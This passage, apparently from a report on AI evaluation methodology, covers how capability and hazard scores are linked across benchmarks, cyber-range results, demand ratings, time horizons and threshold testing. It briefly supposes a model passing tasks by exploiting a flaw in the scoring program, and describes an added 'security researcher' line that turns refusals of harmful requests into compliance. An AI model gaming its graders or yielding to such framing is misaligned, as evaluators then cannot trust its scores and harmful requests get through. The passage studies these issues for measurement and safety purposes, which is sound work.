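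To link the two sets of tasks, an evaluator needs either tasks that both developers use or models that have taken both sets. Shared tasks must be free of differential item functioning between the two developers' models, and a shared model must have the same trait level on both sets.

### One reference model and two sets of tasks

Suppose both developers also test a reference model, R, which passes half of each set. Gaps between models are easiest to compare in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. A's model is then 0.8 logits above R on A's tasks, and B's model is 0.5 above R on B's tasks. If every task has a discrimination of 1, and tasks within a set are equally difficult, these are also gaps in trait level:

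(θ_A − θ_R) − (θ_B − θ_R) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

A's model leads R by 0.8 logits and B's model leads R by 0.5, so A's model seems to be ahead by 0.3. But R's training may have included problems like B's, so that R does 0.6 logits better on B's tasks than its trait level predicts. In that case, B's model is really 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 logits ahead of R, which puts it 0.3 ahead of A's model.

An evaluator can't detect this mistake from the four results. R would pass half of each set if the two sets were equally hard, but also if B's tasks were 0.6 harder and R had a special advantage of 0.6 on them. With several reference models, an evaluator could see whether R was unusual. If such advantages have a standard deviation of 0.6 across unrelated reference models, the error in the link is about 0.6 with one reference model, 0.3 with four and 0.15 with sixteen. Adding reference models wouldn't show whether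 A had tuned its own model to A's tasks.

Even if the link is perfect, sampling error with 40 tasks in each set gives the estimated gap between A's and B's models a standard error of about 0.65. Including the uncertainty about a single reference model raises it to about 0.89. If A's model then appears to lead by 0.3, the probability that it is really ahead is about 63%, assuming there was no earlier reason to favour either model.

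### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest working example of linking covers general capabilities rather than hazards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even when they took different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They treat each benchmark as a single item:

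score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is model m's capability, D_b is benchmark b's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The curve is the same as in the 2PL, but the outcome is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly instead of a pass or a fail. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in two would double its weight.

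The study's response matrix had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of its cells were empty. It included only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, because overlapping scores are needed to place the models on one scale. For example, an early model might have taken WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and MMLU. A later one might have taken MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a third GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. The analyst can then compare the first model with the third although they share no benchmark, but errors build up along such a chain. If each of three links had an independent error of 0.2, the total error would be about 0.35.

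The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. High correlations between benchmarks are the main argument for using one scale. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale. To check the scale, they repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale's zero and unit made little difference to the models' positions. A model's capability also predicted how long a software task it could complete, measured by the time people need for the task, with an R² of 0.85.

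They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on others, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These checks support the overall trend more than the order of two similar models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A Claude model alone would therefore be a poor reference for linking a software test to a visual one, for the same reason that R was in the example.

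More recent models show the same kind of specialisation. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. If software engineering is more relevant to the hazard being assessed, the overall index ranks the two models in the wrong order.

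### What happens when Epoch re-estimates the scale

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can slightly change the score of a model whose own data have not changed. In 2026 Epoch also switched to a Bayesian fitting method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Suppose these models score 0 and 1 before conversion, and a newer model scores 1.8. The newer model's published score is 130 + 20 × 1.8 = 166. If later data raise GPT-5's unconverted score to 1.05, the newer model's published score falls to 130 + 20 × 1.8/1.05, or about 164.3. Other models' distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrink in proportion, so their order stays the same. But if a regulator had set a threshold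 of 165, the newer model would have dropped below it even though the model itself had not changed.

Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for every model's score except those of the two anchor models, which have none because every other model's uncertainty is relative to them. It puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so o3's interval covers nearly three months of progress.

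### What hazard data lack

The nearest thing to a shared hazard scale is the Cyber ECI in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks and fitted them jointly with the rest. The processed results Epoch publishes are scores on whole benchmarks, so outsiders can't use them to check whether individual tasks work differently for different developers' models.

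The Cyber ECI also depends on which skills the available benchmarks cover. An earlier version used about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI says these mostly measured how well models construct exploits, which take advantage of a known weakness. An attacker also has to find the weakness. Epoch scales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether cyber capability is growing faster than other capabilities in the long run.

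Developers' private tests are harder to link. *Epoch AI*, a third-party web page about the organisation, describes an in-house version of the index at Anthropic. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Although this response matrix is large, few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page on the same site, Anthropic used this index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

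Even on identical tasks, results depend on how much effort the testers allow. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured how many hours of expert work are in the cyber tasks that models can complete half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (units of text) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger budget made as much difference as about ten months of progress. If two developers use different budgets, the difference between their results may be due more to the budgets than to the models.

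Selective publication causes a different error. Fitting methods usually assume that missing results are missing for reasons unrelated to their values. This is reasonable when nobody ran an expensive test on an old model, but wrong when a developer left out a result because it was alarming. If a developer runs five equally good tests, each with a standard error of 0.3 logits, and publishes only the lowest result, the model will look on average 0.35 logits less dangerous than it is.

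For general benchmarks, Epoch reduces this problem by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad. Outsiders can't do the same with private hazard tasks.

Many hazard results are also close to 0% or 100%, where they give little information about the trait. A task that a model passes 98% of the time gives about one-thirteenth as much information as one it passes half the time. Epoch includes a model in the general index only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores on a hazard test may stay outside that range for years and then pass through it in a few months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its test suites (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*,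 2026).

Very hard tests can also distort a scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. If the same error occurred with a hazard test, evaluators would expect models to pass it later than they will.

Some item-level data is public. Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety's published scores for each prompt, but those measure refusal rather than capability. Lyptus has released its data on 291 cyber tasks, which may be the best public starting point for a trait model of a dangerous capability.

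### Ten runs through a simulated attack

AISI also tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives results for two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview, and Help Net Security gives the result for GPT-5.5. The intervals below treat the ten runs as independent attempts.

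| Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the chance of completing a run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The later checkpoint completed six runs and the earlier one completed three. If both had the same chance of success, nine completed runs would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

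A two-parameter logistic (2PL) model would add nothing to this table. With one range and three AI models, it has five parameters (three trait levels, one difficulty and one discrimination). Two of them only set the scale, which leaves three to fit three results. It would fit any three results exactly, so it couldn't test whether a common trait exists.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The later Mythos checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one never did. Two checkpoints and two ranges give four results, and the 2PL has four free parameters, so even with this second range no data are left over to test its fit. The earlier checkpoint's zero also gives an infinite estimate.

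An analyst can't treat the 32 steps as independent items, because a model can't reach the twentieth without completing the first nineteen. The analyst could instead estimate the chance of completing each step once the model has reached it. If that chance were the same at every step, a model that completes 30% of runs would fail 3.7% of the steps it attempts, and one that completes 60% would fail 1.6%. This estimate uses how far the failed runs got, but the comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints would still depend on seven failures for one and four for the other.

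Later results don't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the simulation. AISI treats evidence from ranges as weaker than evidence from its 70 shorter tasks because there are few scenarios. It also can't tell whether a model fails a range because it lacks cyber skills or because it can't keep to a plan through a long attack, and a single trait would combine the two.

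AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is strong evidence that the Astra models are better at this task than Sol. However, the results again separate the models perfectly, so a trait model has no finite estimate of discrimination. Pass/fail scoring also ties the two Astra models, although their median times were 42.6 and 15.4 hours.

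Building new ranges is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for extra runs. At the median of $168 per run, 40 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $6,700. AISI needed a security company's help to build that range, and a mistake in the router's configuration still gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Forty runs would measure success on that network more precisely but provide little information about other networks.

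### What an error would cost

Whether such data are good enough depends on the decision. If a researcher wants a rough ranking of many models, two neighbours in the wrong order do little harm. Such an error matters more when a government or customer uses the ranking to choose between two developers, because the choice depends on the order of that pair rather than the average accuracy of the whole list.

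Choosing which models to test further is a better use of an uncertain scale, because evaluators can allow for errors in advance. Suppose they want to find every model at or above some dangerous trait level, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.5. If they examine only models with estimates above that level, they will miss half of the models that are exactly at it. If they lower the cutoff for estimates by 1 unit, they will miss about 2% of those models. With an additional link error of 0.6, they would miss about 10% at the lowered cutoff, and would have to set it about 1.6 units below the dangerous level to get back to 2%. Lowering the cutoff also means testing some models unnecessarily.

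Predicting an untested result is riskier. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it can work. They gave the same 109,564 items to each of 65 models from 26 organisations. They then repeatedly calibrated a trait model on 55 of the models and used it to predict the other ten models' scores on 112 unseen tasks. With only 16 answers to items from other tasks, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

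This is impressive, but the other 55 models had already answered the items in those tasks, and no comparable matrix exists for dangerous capabilities. Krumdick and colleagues also split the models at random instead of by release date and left explicit reasoning models out of their main analysis, so predictions for a new frontier model could be worse. With an average error of 7 points, about one in twenty errors would exceed 17 points if they followed a bell curve. A predicted score could help an evaluator decide which test to run next, but it shouldn't replace a hazard test that a developer chose not to run or publish.

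Mistakes about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold are the most serious. A false negative could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while a false positive could delay a useful one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate.

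Scores on a common scale have no fixed meaning outside the tests, so evaluators still have to establish what a model at a given level can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rank alone doesn't show whether a model meets a threshold, since the best available model may be below it and several lower-ranked ones may be above it. Evaluators can often test whether a model meets a threshold without comparing it with other models.

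### The case for a common scale

Defenders of a common scale can point out that people compare hazard results anyway, usually with less care. Saying that one developer's model has "caught up" with another's assumes that their tests are comparable. With a formal scale, the analyst has to state that assumption, and gaps between predicted and actual scores show where it fails. Ho and colleagues used such gaps to find that Claude and Gemini models are specialised.

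Informal averages can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its index twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 first led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61, then 57 to 55, and then tied with it at 53. Both scores fell because the new tests were harder, which linking could have corrected for. The gap closed because of the choice of which tests to count, and linking could not have settled that choice.

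Different methods have given similar answers for broad comparisons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models on the Cyber ECI. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, and Lyptus estimates 5.7. They tested partly different models at different times, so the estimates agree only roughly. The agreement still suggests that a linked scale can measure a gap of several months between large groups of models, even if it can't separate two leading models.

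A common scale improves on informal comparison only if the uncertainty appears next to the score. In the example of A and B, "A is ahead with a probability of about 63%" is more useful than "A leads by 0.3" and much less likely to mislead a regulator. The stated interval still covers only the errors that the statistical model allows for, so it would not widen to account for a developer withholding its worst result or tuning its model to the test.

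Developers could link their results better without revealing their tasks. Each could run the same set of reference models with public weights on its private tests, using the same tools and token budget, and publish all the results. The reference models would have to come from different families, and some would have to be strong enough to pass a fair share of the tasks. On the hardest hazard tests, models with public weights may all fail, and evaluators would then learn very little about which developer's test is harder.

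## Can AI systems be measured without a population of models?

Reference models help link two tests because their answers show which test is harder. Evaluators wouldn't need them if they could set an item's difficulty without looking at any model's answers. Researchers have tried to do this either by rating what each item demands or by timing how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Evaluators can also do without a scale by testing one model against a fixed threshold or by experimenting on it.

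### Rating what a task demands

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has argued since at least 2017 that AI evaluation should measure abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. The most developed version of this programme is the ADeLe method, which Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) set out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They call a measurement "non-populational" if it depends only on the system under test.

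Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and three example items per level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o then applied every rubric to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might get level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The rubric fixes each level before any model takes the test, whereas other methods that predict difficulty from an item's content learn their weights from the answers of a pool of models.

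To estimate a model's ability on one dimension, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They calculate the model's pass rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

This removes the dependence on a model pool, because no other model's results enter the calculation. Zhou and colleagues add that the estimate doesn't depend on the share of hard items. The Llama model passed 62% of the natural-science items. Repeating the level 5 items 500 times would lower its overall pass rate to below 40%, but its pass rate at level 5 and its estimated ability would stay the same.

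A model's estimated science ability depends on what else the items require. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of having the knowledge for a level 4 science item and, independently, a 60% chance of managing level 4 reasoning. If every level 4 science item also requires level 4 reasoning, the model passes 48% of them and its estimated science ability is just under 4. If none do, it passes 80% and the estimate is well above 4.

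The method also uses humans as a reference group. Zhou and colleagues intended roughly one person in 10^(l−1) to be able to solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule of thumb partly on education statistics and did not measure how many people could solve each item. An item that is easy for people but hard for language models, such as comparing 9.12 with 9.9, would probably get a low rating.

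They also claim that an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3, meaning that the log-odds of passing halve when the level doubles. This is not generally true of logistic curves. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4. As with the 2PL, it is safer to treat the levels like degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not.

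### How well do the ratings predict?

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would pass it. They compared it with two predictors that use the item's text, a random forest given a numerical summary of the words and a fine-tuned Llama model. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen passed item above a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

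| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings' advantage is largest on new benchmarks, where evaluators need predictions most. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for the 18 abilities, because the random forest's inputs are the ratings, not the ability estimates. Six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set, so successful prediction can't show that there are 18 separate abilities.

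Predictions got worse on new benchmarks by a larger margin for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, since there were few at level 5 and the best models passed many of them. They suggest a second rubric for levels 5 to 10. In a later commentary on the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since.

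Using GPT-4o as a judge raises concerns because it rated the demands, helped to grade the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people (0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good), but all five were authors of the paper. GPT-4o was also the most predictable model. Bias in its ratings probably isn't the reason, because both text-based predictors also did best on GPT-4o. A more likely cause is that the researchers removed about 12% of items because the two AI graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers.

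Demand ratings don't correct for differential item functioning either. Each item gets one rating for how unusual it is, even if one developer trained on it and another didn't. A model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1 should pass 27% of level 5 items. If 40% of those items leaked into its training data and it passes all the leaked ones, its pass rate rises to 56%, which raises its estimated ability.

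### Measuring tendencies with an ideal band

More ability rarely hurts, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the approach to such tendencies, which they call propensities. They give each item an ideal band, from b₁ to b₂, and let the chance of success fall on both sides:

P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ))

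Here θ is the model's level on the propensity, and A makes the curve peak at 100% in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrower bands, which keeps the chance close to 50% at each edge.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. In this example, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If the slope before the adjustment for width is 1, a model at −1 succeeds every time, one at 0 succeeds 90% of the time, one at 1 54% of the time and one at 3 4% of the time.

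Without an upper edge, the formula becomes the 2PL. Harmful and harmless requests could both go on one scale of readiness to refuse, since a harmful request would have no upper edge and a harmless one no lower edge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, but not refusal. GPT-4.1 rated the bands. Twelve models answered about 250 easy questions on each propensity, under seven system prompts that pushed them to different degrees in one direction or the other.

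The estimates usually moved with the prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 for 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for only 4 of the 12 models on introversion. The estimates therefore respond to deliberate changes, which a factor analysis cannot show. The correlation is weaker evidence about how models behave without such prompts, because a model can produce it just by following instructions.

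Adding propensity ratings to the 18 ability ratings improved predictions only slightly. On six benchmarks not designed to test propensities, the AUROC rose by 0.0015 when the predictor had trained on all six, which could easily be chance. It rose by 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen (p = 0.007). That p-value treats 12 models from four families as independent, so the population problem also affects the test of whether the method works. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies rubrics and item sets that others could use to repeat the test.

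### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sets difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length t. An AI model then passes or fails each task, and METR fits

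P(pass) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The equation resembles the 2PL, but the slope β belongs to the model instead of the item. METR can therefore fit each model's curve from that model's results alone.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the task length that models completed 80% of the time was about a quarter of their 50% horizon, which corresponds to β = 1. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate in METR's data, doubling every 212 or 213 days, which is some evidence that the method tracks something real.

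*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both gave similar rankings of models and horizons of similar size. For long tasks, though, the two curves can give very different answers. These are the chances of success for a model with a one-hour horizon:

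| Length of task | METR's curve, β = 1 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.002% |

If the 16-hour task were a cyberattack, the choice of curve would matter far more than a small error in the horizon. Evaluators can't choose between the curves without results on long tasks.

Adding other models to the test doesn't change a model's time horizon, and hours are easier to understand than a trait level of 1.3. But the horizon depends on who was timed and on which tasks. Because METR averages only successful attempts, a task counts as two hours long if four people finish it in two hours and six others give up after eight. The Project Euler study describes horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline, not as fixed properties of a model.

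Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better. But they used IRT to estimate difficulty from the 26 systems' answers, so their check of the human-time scale relied on a pool of models, which the scale was meant to make unnecessary.

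The ADeLe Team objects that any single dimension leaves out too much, and notes that METR's measure resembles the team's own rubric for how long a task takes. The team is promoting a rival method, but its predictions did improve when it used more dimensions.

### Too few long tasks

A strong model's horizon can depend on a few tasks. Suppose a model passes every task shorter than 16 hours, the test has only ten 16-hour tasks, and β is 1. If those ten tasks alone determine the horizon and the model passes six, the estimated horizon is 24 hours. The 95% interval for its pass rate on such tasks is 26% to 88%, which corresponds to horizons of about 6 to 115 hours. If the model passes all ten, the estimate is infinite.

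When a test has only ten tasks, a model's score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. A model that solves six tasks legitimately, passes two by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program and fails the other two would score 80% if the exploits count as passes and 60% if they count as failures.

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Pass rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 | 24 hours |
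| Leave them out | 6 of 8 | 48 hours |
| Count them as passes | 8 of 10 | 64 hours |

An evaluator should publish all three figures, since none is clearly the correct one and the gap between them is larger than many differences between models. Counting the runs as failures treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have solved without cheating, while counting them as passes credits it with work it didn't do.

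### Testing against a threshold

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is too dangerous to release doesn't need to place the model on a psychometric scale. Suppose a developer will add safeguards unless the model's chance of completing a specified attack is below 10%. If the true chance were 10%, the model would fail 29 independent attempts in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so 29 consecutive failures rule out a chance of 10% or more with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 consecutive failures.

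This calculation uses no other models, item parameters or population-based prior. It also works when a model fails every time, a case in which a 2PL gives no finite ability estimate. Two developers could compare their results if they used the same attack, tools and budget.

The test can't support claims about other attacks. If an evaluator draws five attacks at random from a large class and the model always fails all five, the model might still be able to complete up to 45% of the class (at 95% confidence). Repeating the same five attacks a thousand times doesn't lower that figure. The evaluator now has to define a population of tasks instead of a population of models, which may be just as hard because it means listing every attack that matters.

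### Experiments on one model

Sühr and colleagues see experiments on single models as an advantage over human testing. They adopt the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard that a good test should put a theory at serious risk of failing. Many comparisons of AI and human personality don't meet that standard. On one well-known inventory, people's average scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, so its average of 3 falls within the human range. An evaluator can detect this by giving the model each statement and its opposite. If the model agrees with both, its score provides little evidence about its personality.

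The same design works for safety. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 harmful requests, once as they are and once with an added line claiming that the user is a security researcher. The line turns 30 refusals into compliance and 10 cases of compliance into refusals. The refusal rate falls by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so the line very probably makes this model less safe on requests like these. Running each version several times would separate the line's effect from the model's variation between runs.

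Researchers can use controlled fine-tuning to study questions that factor analysis leaves open, such as whether refusing to help with malware and refusing to help with weapons depend on the same mechanism. They could train several copies of a model to comply with malware requests, and train control copies for just as long on harmless material. If refusals of weapons requests fell from 90% to 60% in the first group and stayed near 90% in the second, the two behaviours would be linked in this model. However, the training might have created that link, rather than acted on a mechanism that already existed. Results can also depend on the training method, as they did for subliminal learning.

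Such experiments avoid the problem of choosing a pool only if the claim is about one model. Researchers who want to say that language models in general behave this way have to repeat the experiment on several models, and decide which ones to include and how to count closely related models.

Sühr and colleagues also suggest using fine-tuning to make comparisons between models fairer. If two developers' models have had different amounts of practice on a type of task, researchers can train both on the same practice material before testing them, which reduces the advantage of the model with more prior practice. This method requires access to the models' weights or to a fine-tuning service, and it measures what each model can do after extra training rather than what it could do when released. For models with public weights, that may be the more relevant measure of hazard, because anyone can give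 them the same training.
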